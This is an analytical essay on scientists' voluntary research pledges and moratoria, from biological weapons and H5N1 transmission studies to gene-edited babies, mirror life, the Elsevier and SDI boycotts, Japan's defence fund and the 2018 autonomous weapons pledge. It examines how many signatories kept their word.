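In July 1988 an American group then called the Committee for Responsible Genetics began circulating a pledge among university biologists. At the launch, Christian Anfinsen, a Nobel prizewinner at Johns Hopkins University, said that the United States and the Soviet Union could each develop warheads to spread anthrax within six months (Stars and Stripes, 1988). The signatories opposed any military use of their research, but they promised only to do no research or teaching that they knew would help to develop chemical or biological weapons.

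The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already prohibited biological weapons but allowed research on defences against them. The Reagan administration had greatly expanded the Army's defensive programme, and the Pentagon was asking for $300 million to accelerate it. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued at the pledge's launch that the distinction between defence and attack was weak, because a country preparing an attack starts by developing a vaccine. The pledge did not settle whether a signatory could work on such a vaccine for the Army. Sidel, who urged physicians to sign, thought that military sponsorship was the problem and proposed in *Warfare* (1995) that civilian agencies take over the medical research.

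Five hundred scientists had signed the pledge by its launch, and more than 800 by October 1989. *The High Cost of Whiz Kids*, a Los Angeles Times editorial, sympathised with them but noted that the Pentagon did not seem worried about finding other researchers. Nobody appears to have tracked the signatories afterwards or asked how many had ever taken Army money. King said that the Pentagon was recruiting biologists, so some signatories may have turned down offers.

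Individual refusals had already done little to stop work on biological weapons. Sidel recalls that the bacteriologist Theodor Rosebury worked on them during the Second World War because he believed the emergency required it, and refused to afterwards. The American programme continued without him for more than twenty years, until President Nixon ended it in 1969. The Defense Department said the weapons lacked military usefulness.

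The organisers also misjudged where the danger was greatest. In July 1989 Anfinsen (1989) wrote to Marshall Nirenberg, another Nobel prizewinner, that the treaty was threatened "not by some small signatory nation openly violating its provisions" but by growing military interest in biology at home and abroad. That October Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a vast secret Soviet programme to make biological weapons. The programme breached the treaty, and a pledge among American academics could not have affected it.

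The same group had more success with legislation. Francis Boyle, a law professor who advised it, has said that he drafted the bill that became the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act. Bush signed it in May 1990 and said in *Statement on Signing the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (Bush, 1990) that it would impose new criminal penalties on those who contributed to the spread of such weapons. The Act covered people who had not signed the pledge, though it too exempted defensive work. The organisers also planned to present the signatures at the treaty's 1991 review conference and ask for inspections. Governments later negotiated over an inspection system, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft.

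### The bird flu pause

By late 2011 Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin had each made a bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. On 20 December the US government, on the advice of its biosecurity board, asked *Nature* and *Science* to publish only the main conclusions, as Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) recounts. The 60-day pause in the research followed a month later. According to CIDRAP, Paul Keim, who chaired the board, promoted it with Fouchier and Kawaoka, and they modelled it partly on the recombinant DNA moratorium.

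The pause covered attempts to make H5N1 more transmissible and experiments with the live viruses that had already spread between ferrets (University of Wisconsin–Madison, *Flu researchers pause for thought*, 2012). *Pause on avian flu transmission research* (Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, 2012) lists leading influenza researchers from Europe, the United States, China and Japan, some of them at government laboratories. Other teams could have gone ahead, but few had both the viruses and the secure laboratories.

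The pause, planned for sixty days, lasted a year. The biosecurity board changed its mind about the two papers, and the journals had published both in full by June 2012, but the researchers extended the pause so that governments could review safety conditions. Canada's public health agency wanted such viruses kept in laboratories of the highest security level, while the Dutch government's advisers accepted a strengthened version of the level below.

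In October 2012 three of the organisers, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka, argued in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended* that the work was essential for preparing for a pandemic and that researchers with their governments' approval should resume. The full group ended the pause in January 2013. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues explained that its aims "have been met in some countries and are close to being met in others". They asked researchers to wait in countries where the government had not yet decided, which then included the United States. There was no meeting like Asilomar at which critics of the experiments and the researchers doing them agreed on terms.

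The US government stopped the work again in October 2014, after accidents in federal laboratories that summer, including one that may have exposed staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to live anthrax. This time it withheld new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals, and it asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review of each proposal. Reviewers later approved projects by both Fouchier and Kawaoka. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding of dangerous research of this kind, pending a new policy.

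The funding pause lasted three times as long as the voluntary one. The researchers could not end it themselves, but it applied only to work that needed American funding.

### Gene-edited babies

By 2015 the gene-editing tool CRISPR had made it plausible to change the DNA of a human embryo, and so of the resulting person's descendants. In March of that year two groups of scientists published warnings, one in *Nature* and one in *Science*. Drug Discovery News' *Out of order* compared them to Asilomar, almost exactly forty years earlier. The comparison was partly apt, since Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter, also co-wrote the *Science* warning, which strongly discouraged anyone from trying to create a gene-edited child.

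In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, declared that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" with clinical use of human germline editing until the safety questions were settled and society broadly agreed. They did not call this a moratorium or ask anyone to sign a pledge, so the many laboratories and fertility clinics that might have tried it had made no promise to refrain. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies listed strict conditions under which a clinical trial might be acceptable, which made it easier to interpret the position as conditional permission.

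He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos to make the children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. A third child followed in 2019. Baltimore denounced the work at a second summit, in Hong Kong. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Gene Editing* (2018), written that week, suggested that if He Jiankui had read the 2015 statement, he "did not see it as a red light". Francis Collins, the NIH director, said scientists needed to develop a "binding international consensus".

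Dozens of people could have raised the alarm. Ryan Ferrell, whom He Jiankui had hired to handle publicity, listed sixty people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. Ferrell gave the list to the journalist Jon Cohen, whose *The untold story of the circle of trust* (2019) reports that it included leading scientists in China and the United States, among them the Nobel prizewinner Craig Mello. According to the Associated Press' *Chinese scientist He Jiankui told US Nobelist about gene-edited babies*, Mello learned of the experiment in April 2018 and objected that it was a big risk, but stayed on as an adviser to one of He Jiankui's companies until the news broke.

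Three Stanford scientists, William Hurlbut, Matthew Porteus and Stephen Quake, had been in extensive contact with He Jiankui, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Could anyone have stopped gene-edited babies experiment* (2018). Stanford later cleared all three of misconduct. Michael Deem of Rice University, who had supervised He's doctorate, was apparently closer to the work. Williams, in *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies*, cites a report that Deem regularly received data on the participants during the trial. Deem denies this through his lawyers. Rice investigated him, and he has since left the university.

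Some of the people who knew tried to dissuade him in private. Kofler (2019), in *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies*, writes that those who explained their silence said they were unsure of his intentions. The lack of anywhere to report such a plan probably contributed, and Schaefer, Labude and colleagues (2020) proposed creating a reporting system in *International Reporting Mechanism for Unethical Germline Gene Editing Experiments Is Needed*. Still, someone who had pledged only to refrain from the work could stay silent without breaking the pledge.

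In December 2019, a Chinese criminal court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It also convicted two of his colleagues. Investigators had found that his team forged its ethics approval. China's 2003 guidelines already ruled out pregnancies with edited embryos but carried no penalty. A change to the criminal law that took effect in March 2021 made implanting an edited embryo a crime. By then, according to The Scientist, fertility clinics had sought his advice after he announced the first births from edited embryos.

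In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium on gene-edited babies for a fixed period, perhaps five years. The NIH supported them. Baltimore and other prominent scientists objected to the word "moratorium", partly because a moratorium might prove hard to lift.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA is made of right-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would have right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA.

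In 2019 researchers at a meeting backed by the US National Science Foundation were enthusiastic about creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. By 2024 many of them had changed their minds, according to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. An immune system recognises a microbe largely by the shape of its molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without meeting much resistance. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it.

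The warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Science* in December, alongside a 299-page technical report. Its 38 authors recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, that research with that goal not be permitted, and that funders make clear they would not pay for it. Much of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for mirror bacteria, but according to the technical report, some nutrients with no handedness, such as glycerol, could sustain them.

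Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, clearly gave up work of her own. She told the Guardian, according to Common Dreams (2024), that she had been working towards a mirror cell and "changed track" in 2023 after studying the risks. It is less clear what the other authors gave up. Some had never tried to build a mirror cell. Michael Kay of the University of Utah, another author, develops mirror-image protein fragments as possible drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. His work falls outside the recommendation, which concerns whole organisms that can reproduce.

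The authors have since organised panels and helped found a non-profit, the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, to support discussion of the risks. In 2025 the international bioethics committee of UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, but governments are free to ignore its advice. A funder's refusal to support the work would matter more in practice, because the authors think a mirror bacterium is at least a decade away and would take a large, expensive effort to build.

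### How the cases differ

| Case | What people were to avoid | How long | Who could do the work | Commercial interest | Rule that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Seven months | A few laboratories, mostly with NIH money | Strong and growing | Interim NIH rules at once, full guidelines in 1976 |
| Biological weapons | Research furthering such weapons | No end date | Many university biologists and state laboratories | Little | US criminal law in 1990, beside the 1972 treaty |
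| Bird flu | Making H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | One year | A small number of specialised teams | Little | US funding pause 2014–17, then case-by-case review |
| Gene-edited babies | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Open-ended from 2015 | Many laboratories working with fertility clinics | Some, from fertility clinics | Chinese criminal law from 2021 |
| Mirror life | Making whole mirror organisms | Open-ended from 2024 | Nobody yet | In mirror molecules, not in cells | International advice |

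Whether a pledge held seems to have depended more on the number of capable laboratories than on commercial interest. The recombinant DNA halt held in a small field even though money was already coming in, perhaps because a seven-month delay would have mattered little to a future company. Signatories also appear to have kept the bird flu pause, and that field was small too. He Jiankui had signed nothing and worked in a field where many people could do what he did.

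Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of noticing a danger, stopping, writing rules and resuming safely. *Taking responsibility*, a critique written for the meeting's fiftieth anniversary, calls it "near-mythic" and argues that scientists' self-regulation can secure public acceptance for a while but breeds distrust in the long run. The political fight of 1977 is some evidence for this, since the guidelines did not reassure everybody. But Congress left the scientists in charge, so the model worked by their own standard.

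Cook-Deegan gives a more practical reason for doubt. He writes that scientists followed the guidelines at first because they feared the hazard, and later because they understood that a breach could lose them public trust. He thinks more people would have broken rules that were more burdensome or less flexible. He compares the research to a motor race, where it is one thing to hold position for a few laps and "quite another to put a permanent governor on the engine". The NIH also paid for the vast majority of the work and could withdraw its money, which helps explain why the rules held after the voluntary halt ended.

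The bird flu researchers worked in a small field, and an American funder had similar power over much of it. They kept their pause but could not settle the dispute that had caused it, because the critics objected to the experiments themselves, and better laboratories did not resolve that objection. In the 1975 debate over recombinant DNA, both sides could expect to learn from evidence how dangerous the work was and to relax the rules as it came in.

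Scientists able to contribute to mirror life warned about it before anybody could build it, an advantage the 2015 calls on gene editing lacked. However, the scientists are asking colleagues to give up a goal for as long as the danger stands, whereas Berg asked them to wait a few months. Berg relied on voluntary restraint the first time, but when he joined the 2019 call on gene-edited babies, he and his co-signatories asked governments to declare publicly that they would not allow such births during the moratorium.

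## Counts: how many signatories kept their word

Counting broken promises requires a list of signatories and a record of what they did afterwards. With thousands of signatories, that means matching each name to a grant, a contract or a paper, and hardly anybody has done it. The evidence on the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge is a patchy set of contracts and company announcements. The most careful count is of a boycott of an academic publisher, which is a useful benchmark because scientific papers are public and usually dated.

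### The boycott of Elsevier

In January 2012 the mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote a blog post attacking Elsevier, one of the largest academic publishers. Critics objected to its prices, its sale of journals in large bundles and its efforts to restrict free access to research. On a website called The Cost of Knowledge, researchers could promise not to publish in Elsevier journals, not to review papers for them or not to do editorial work. Nearly 16,000 people signed over the next four years, and more than 80 per cent of them promised not to publish.

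Heyman, Moors and Storms (2016), in *On the Cost of Knowledge*, checked whether the signatories had kept that promise. The work was slow, so they limited it to chemistry and psychology, with about 500 signatories each. They searched Google Scholar, ResearchGate, LinkedIn and personal websites to list each person's publications. The website's creator gave them the dates of signing, and many Elsevier papers state when the journal received the manuscript, so they could usually tell whether a signatory had submitted a paper before or after signing. Where they couldn't tell, they assumed that the signatory had kept the promise.

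Of the signatories, 21 per cent could not be identified and 19 per cent had apparently published nothing since signing. Another 23 per cent had published with Elsevier, and the remaining 37 per cent had published only elsewhere. A larger share broke the pledge in chemistry (29 per cent) than in psychology (17 per cent).

### From names to breaches

These percentages give quite different answers depending on what one divides by. In round figures, for 1,000 signatories:

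| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Signed the promise | 1,000 |
| Traceable | 790 |
| Traceable, and published something after signing | 600 |
| Published with Elsevier after signing | 230 |

Twenty-three per cent of all signatories are known to have broken their promise. But those who published nothing had no chance to break it, and nobody knows what the untraceable ones did. Heyman and colleagues therefore divided the 230 who broke it by the 600 who could be traced and had published, and got 38 per cent.

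Because 210 signatories could not be traced, the true rate could lie anywhere between 28 and 54 per cent, a much wider range than the ordinary sampling error of about four points either way on a random sample of 600 people. If all 210 went on publishing and always avoided Elsevier, the rate would be 230 out of 810, or 28 per cent. If all of them published with Elsevier, it would be 440 out of 810, or 54 per cent. Neither extreme is likely, since many people with no online trace have probably left research, and the more of them who stopped publishing, the closer the true rate is to 38 per cent.

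The breach rate depends even more on what counts as a breach. A paper may have a dozen authors, and usually the first or last author chooses the journal. Among the signatories who published with Elsevier, 65 per cent in chemistry and 46 per cent in psychology were neither first, last nor sole author. Heyman and colleagues do not say whether these shares count people or papers. If they count people, only about 97 of the 230 were first, last or sole author, and counting only those lowers the breach rate to 16 per cent. On a stricter view, the others also broke the pledge, because they could have taken their names off the paper. Some signatories wrote when they signed that they might not always get to choose the journal.

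Other errors could make the count of broken promises too high or too low. Some signatories may have broken theirs unknowingly because they didn't realise that Elsevier owned *Cell* and *Neuron*. The researchers could see only papers that journals had accepted, so they missed signatories who broke the promise by submitting a paper that was rejected. They also covered four years at most, and signatories have more chances to break a promise with no end date as time passes.

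The study has no comparison group of researchers who didn't sign, so it can't show whether the promise changed anybody's behaviour. Even with a 38 per cent breach rate, the promise could have had a large effect. A chemist who writes six papers in four years and normally sends a quarter of them to Elsevier would, without the promise, have an 82 per cent chance of sending at least one there. If most signatories were like that, the promise substantially cut their dealings with Elsevier. The same arithmetic may explain some of the gap between the two fields, if chemists publish more papers than psychologists do.

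Elsevier's one quick concession was to drop its support for an American bill to restrict open access to research. It did so in 2012, the year the boycott began, when signatories had hardly had time to keep or break their word, so compliance played no part. Heyman and colleagues attributed the concession to bad publicity. They estimated that about 5,000 researchers in all fields were clearly keeping the promise, a number they called "a drop in the ocean", and thought that further change would need universities or funders to join in. Dutch universities did so in 2015, asking journal editors to resign, and soon reached an agreement with Elsevier on open access.

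### The Star Wars boycott

The American academics who pledged to refuse money from the SDI missile-defence programme made a promise that was unusually easy to check because it named a single funder. But nobody appears to have published a comparison of the signatories with SDI grant recipients, so the lack of well-known cases of a signatory taking the money is weak evidence that they kept their word. Tufts University came closest to producing the record needed for such a comparison. Its faculty voted in October 1985 that SDI research should not take place on campus, but the administration declined to enforce the vote. A year later the faculty decided that the university's monthly journal should list research projects and mark the proposals that involved SDI money. According to an early 1988 article by Steve Nadis in the left-wing magazine Science for the People, the list had appeared in one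 issue.

The organisers counted signatures instead. John Kogut and Michael Weissman at the University of Illinois and Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright at Cornell began circulating the pledge in the summer of 1985. Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reports that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed by May 1986. Graduate students seldom apply for research contracts in their own names, so over 40 per cent of the signatories had little chance to break the first half of the pledge, which was not to solicit SDI money. They could still turn down a place on a professor's SDI project.

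By early 1988 the organisers had more than 7,000 American signatures and over 12,000 worldwide, including 3,000 from Japan. At least half the faculty had signed in each of 112 science and engineering departments at 71 American institutions. The organisers did not publish a list of the departments where they had tried and fallen short, so the share that reached this level cannot be calculated.

Support was strongest in physics. At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty had signed by the end of September 1985, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* gives 75 per cent for physics and 60 per cent for mathematics at Princeton. Engineers were less willing to sign. The director of electrical engineering at Cornell told Physics Today in 1985 that between a fifth and a quarter of his faculty had expressed some interest in SDI contracts, chiefly those working on microwaves, electronic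 devices and particle beams, skills that a beam-weapons programme needed. Simon Worden, an assistant to the head of the SDI programme, said in 1986 that only a small percentage of engineers and technical people had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research anyway.

Hardly anyone in the government and industrial laboratories could have signed the pledge. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, explained that staff there did not solicit funds, so promising not to work on SDI would have amounted to resigning. He and others instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit the programme to exploratory research. More than 2,100 scientists from over 130 laboratories signed the letter, which did not commit them to refusing anything.

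Signing the pledge probably didn't mean objecting to the research itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group opposed to SDI, paid for a telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. The physicists polled opposed deploying a missile defence by 62 per cent to 23, but favoured basic laboratory research on it by 77 to 21. The pledge asked people to refuse money for that research. Many may have signed chiefly as a political statement, and a later teaching text, the American Physical Society's *Interface with the Public*, points out that scientists who merely wanted to avoid the money could have done so silently.

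The programme had no shortage of applicants. It could fund only about 300 of the 3,000 unsolicited proposals it reported in 1986, so the boycott would have had to drive away another nine in ten applicants before any project went without one. The figure of 3,000 may be too high, since the office's recruiting drive had brought in some 3,000 inquiries in 1985, which take little effort to send and may have been counted as proposals. Gronlund conceded to the Los Angeles Times that "there are lots of people still willing to work on it".

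The organisers' better argument was about the quality of the scientists who refused. James Ionson, the programme's chief scientist, had said he wanted the country's most brilliant minds. According to Nadis, when many of them turned him down, he replied that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". A spokesman said in October 1987 that the boycott had had "absolutely no impact", but a year earlier General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, had said that the campaign was having "a lot of impact" and that he would have liked many of the signatories on his side. He seems to have meant their public support, which the pledge had set out to withhold.

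Some people did give up work. David Parnas, a computer scientist, resigned in 1985 from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. Richard Ruquist, a physicist with 27 years in defence research, left a well-paid job at a contractor in 1987. Nadis profiled ten people who had refused such work, but did not say which had signed the pledge, and at least two had avoided military money for years before. Science for the People was also not a neutral judge of protests. The same article says the Göttingen declaration "completely killed" a West German bomb project, but there was no such project.

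Signing could hurt even people who never wanted SDI money. In 1985 the director of an Army engineering laboratory at the University of Illinois ordered his staff to stop working with scientists who had publicly opposed the programme, though he withdrew the order after criticism. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, said in 1986 that professors were free to speak out and he was free not to fund them. Officials who refused to fund signatories would have made the pledge easier to keep, because those signatories would have had no SDI money to turn down.

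The pledge was mainly meant to influence Congress. The administration's budget for missile defence grew from $980 million in 1983 to a proposed $5.7 billion for 1988, and Congress tried to cut about $2 billion from that. Kogut, in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*, claimed that the campaign had convinced many members of Congress. A congressional aide who worked on the issue could not say how much of the change in mood came from the boycott, and there were other strong reasons for it. In April 1987 an American Physical Society study, which needed physicists willing to examine the technology closely, found that it would take at least ten years of intensive research to learn whether lasers and similar weapons could provide an effective defence.

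By then the boycott was losing momentum. Vera Kistiakowsky, who had circulated the pledge at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, saw little value in pressing people who had already declined to sign. The programme outlived the campaign by several years. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, Defense Secretary Les Aspin replaced the SDI office with one focused on ground-based defences. The United States had put no missile interceptors into orbit by then. President Trump revived the idea in January 2025, when he ordered plans for a national missile shield that included interceptors in space.

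### Japan's fund for defence research

Japan's defence ministry counts applications to its research fund every year, but the applicants never signed a pledge, so the counts don't show how many signatories kept their word.

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, resolved in 1950 never to take part in research for war. It renewed the vow in 1967, after news that the US Army had helped pay for an international physics conference in Japan, and this time rejected research "for military purposes". The council issued both statements on behalf of scientists generally and had no way to enforce them.

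In 2015 the defence ministry began paying outside researchers for basic research that might later be useful for defence. It says that its staff do not interfere in the work and that researchers may publish their results. *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* (Asonuma, 2015), written by a ministry official, reports that the ministry accepted nine of 109 applications in the first year. The Science Council responded in March 2017 with a third statement, which reaffirmed the first two. The Council objected that the government would intervene too heavily in research under the fund. It asked universities to review the ethics of any project that might count as military, but did not tell researchers not to apply.

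The yearly budgets up to 2025 come from the defence ministry's *安全保障技術研究推進制度の概要*. The university applications for 2023 to 2026 come from Diao (2026), *威逼利诱本国大学研究军事技术，日方意欲何为？*, a Chinese news report that cites a British defence publication.

| Year | Fund's budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 |
| 2018–22 | 9.5 to 10.1 a year | 12 or fewer each year |
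| 2023 | 11.2 | 28 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 |
| 2026 | 12.9 | 291 |

Between 2016 and 2017, the fund's budget grew eighteenfold and total applications rose from 44 to 104, but universities submitted one fewer than the year before. The increase came from companies and government institutes, and universities continued to hold back for five more years. The Science Council's statement had at least some part in this. In 2018 Hokkaido University gave up a project that the fund was already paying for, out of respect for the statement. But university applications had already dropped by more than half in 2016, before the council issued its statement, perhaps because the first round had rejected so many applicants or because there was a public argument about the fund. The statement may have mostly reinforced an existing reluctance.

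Universities then became less reluctant to apply. The ministry's notice, *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), confirms that they submitted 123 applications in 2025, 36 per cent of the total. A year later, more than half of the 560 applications came from universities. J-CAST News's *小泉進次郎防衛相、防衛研究への大学応募急増を歓迎 「姿勢は明らかに変わってきた」* (2026) reports that Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi welcomed the result and said that academia's attitude to defence had clearly changed.

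Attitudes are probably only part of the explanation. The fund's budget has barely grown since 2017, so researchers were not responding to a surge in defence money, but their other funding had shrunk. Diao reports that the government has cut its operating grants to national universities by more than 10 per cent, and cites an estimate in the newspaper Asahi Shimbun that the grants' real value has at least halved in ten years because of the weak yen and the rising cost of materials. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites both financial pressure and shifting attitudes. Takayuki Kodera, who leads a coalition of academics against military research, warns that scientists who depend on the defence budget will have to go along with what the government wants.

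The recent figures are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the ministry also changed what it was offering. It added subsidies to its research contracts in 2025 and opened the fund to medicine and medical engineering in 2026, according to the Chinese magazine Huanqiu Zazhi's *日本这盘棋，下得有点大* (2026). Sputnik's *日本“軍事研究”資助應徵數激增* (2026), citing the Kyodo news agency, reports that of the 47 projects the ministry chose in 2026, 14 were subsidies for researchers' own work and 11 were medical, the largest group by subject. A doctor who would never have applied to work on materials for aircraft might well apply to do medical research.

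The count also has limits. The ministry classifies each application by the lead researcher's employer, so the count leaves out academics who join a project led by a company. The ministry's university category also includes technical colleges and shared research institutes. And 291 applications is few for a country with well over 100,000 university academics, most of whom would have had no reason to apply anyway.

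In 2026 the defence ministry chose 30 university projects, up from 20 the year before, and 11 universities won funding for the first time. One was Nagoya University, for work on high-power millimetre-wave transistors, which have both civilian and military uses. In 1987 Nagoya's staff and students adopted a peace charter promising not to do research or teaching for the purpose of war. Whether the transistor project breaks that promise depends on whether basic research funded by a defence ministry counts as research for war.

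## Public records: the signatories of the 2018 autonomous weapons pledge

In 2018, AI researchers abroad and South Korea's leading science university, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), argued over which defence research an academic promise rules out, a question much like Nagoya's. That February, KAIST had opened a centre for military uses of AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Park (2018), in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'*, reports that KAIST and Hanwha's press release referred to joining a global competition to develop autonomous arms.

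### The threat to boycott KAIST

On 4 April Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, released a letter from more than 50 AI and robotics researchers in 30 countries. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints the letter. The signatories said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join any project involving it until its president gave assurances that the centre would not develop "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control".

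They didn't ask KAIST to close the centre or drop Hanwha. Walsh accepted some military uses of AI and called clearing minefields a perfect job for a robot, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university 'killer robots' boycott called off* (2018).

KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Its president, Sung-Chul Shin, wrote to the signatories that the university had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on weapons without meaningful human control. Walsh and his co-signatories called off the boycott on 9 April, five days after it began.

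It is hard to say what KAIST gave up. During the boycott, the university said it would continue its defence research with Hanwha. Park lists the centre's four main projects: a command system, navigation for an unmanned submarine, a system for training aircrew, and object tracking. None of these is an autonomous weapon, though most could be used in one. The researchers accepted Shin's assurance without asking for inspections. If KAIST had never meant to build such weapons, they obtained only a public statement. Korean media had reported that the centre was also working on armed quadcopters, and if that was true, the statement may have made that work harder to continue.

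KAIST has since done a good deal more military research. In 2023 it opened a centre with Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the Hanwha group, to help unmanned military vehicles navigate rough ground, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology*. In July 2025 it agreed to set up another with the missile maker LIG Nex1. The Asia Business Daily's *KAIST and LIG Nex1 to Collaborate* adds that the two were already working together on swarms of military robots, including their use in reconnaissance and interception. The vehicle project fits Shin's assurance because it involves finding routes, not choosing targets. Whether the swarm work does too depends on who decides to fire, which KAIST's announcement did not cover.

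The researchers had leverage over KAIST because it depends on foreign academics for visits, joint papers and reputation. Arms companies and armies don't depend on them for these things.

### The pledge and its wording

Three months later Walsh helped the Future of Life Institute organise a much broader pledge. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, announced it on 18 July 2018 at an AI conference in Stockholm. The signatories promised to "neither participate in nor support" work on lethal autonomous weapons, and they applied this to the weapons' development and manufacture as well as to trade in them and their use. They wrote that they were holding themselves to this standard because international law did not yet forbid such weapons.

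The institute's press release, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), defines autonomous weapons more exactly than the pledge does, as systems that can identify, target and kill a person without a human making the final decision. It excludes the drones then in use, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. Someone who wrote software to shoot down incoming missiles would therefore have kept the pledge, as would someone who worked on a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire.

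Over 160 organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 people from 90 countries had signed the pledge at its launch. Quartz's *Top AI researchers say they won't make killer robots* put the number of people at more than 2,600 on the same day. Within weeks UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the United Nations and signed the pledge, counted over 230 organisations and over 3,000 people.

The pledge does not provide for monitoring, reports from signatories, penalties or withdrawal. On the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* page, the form for adding names includes the words "To express your support". Someone filling it in could easily have thought they were signing a petition, but the pledge was a promise about their own conduct with no end date.

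### What the best-known signatories did

Nobody appears to have tracked what all the signatories did afterward, and the public record is good only for famous people and for companies that announce their contracts.

For the signatories at Google, much of the evidence comes from one critic. Alex Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published in July 2026, describes how he tried to stop his employer from signing a contract with the US military and resigned when he failed. He was trying to persuade several of the people he criticises, so his essay is a participant's account. The job changes are better documented, since Google's chief executive announced them in a staff memo, Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Bloomberg has reported on the military work of Elon Musk's companies.

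| Signatory | Words at issue | Later conduct | Explanation given | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "support" | Built Gemini, the AI model that Google agreed in April 2026 to supply for classified military work | Reviews weigh benefits against harms | Turner |
| Demis Hassabis, DeepMind co-founder | "support" | Co-wrote the February 2025 revision that removed Google's ban on AI for weapons; ran DeepMind until August 2026, then became its chair | Companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail | Turner; Pichai and Hassabis |
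| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | "support" | Stayed after the April 2026 contract | None in Turner's account | Turner |
| Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind co-founder | "support" | Left Google in 2022; has led Microsoft's AI division since March 2024, while Microsoft sells AI services to armed forces | None known | Quartz for the signature |
| Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist | "support" | Stayed after the April 2026 contract; Google announced his departure on 5 August 2026 | Wanted to try something new | Turner; Pichai and Hassabis |
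| Elon Musk | "participate", "development" | His company xAI won a US military contract in July 2025 and, with SpaceX, had entered a drone-swarm contest by February 2026 | None known | Conn for the signature; Bloomberg |
| Clearpath Robotics | "manufacture", "trade" | No armed robots known; promised again in October 2022 | Objects to the weapons on principle | Conn |
| Stuart Russell | All | No weapons work known; campaigned for a treaty | None needed | Conn; Turner |
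| Yoshua Bengio | All | No weapons work known; signed the 2025 call for AI red lines | None needed | Conn; Turner |

Clearpath, a Canadian maker of unmanned vehicles, probably had the most to lose among the signatories that kept the pledge. In 2014 it announced that it would not build armed robots that take humans out of the decision, even if this cost it future sales, but would continue to supply military researchers. Ryan Gariepy, a co-founder, restated its objection to such weapons when the company signed in 2018, and no armed Clearpath robot has been publicly reported since. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of factory equipment, bought the company in 2023.

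Russell and Bengio kept the pledge. This is unsurprising, since they are university researchers who had opposed these weapons for years and gave up very little by signing.

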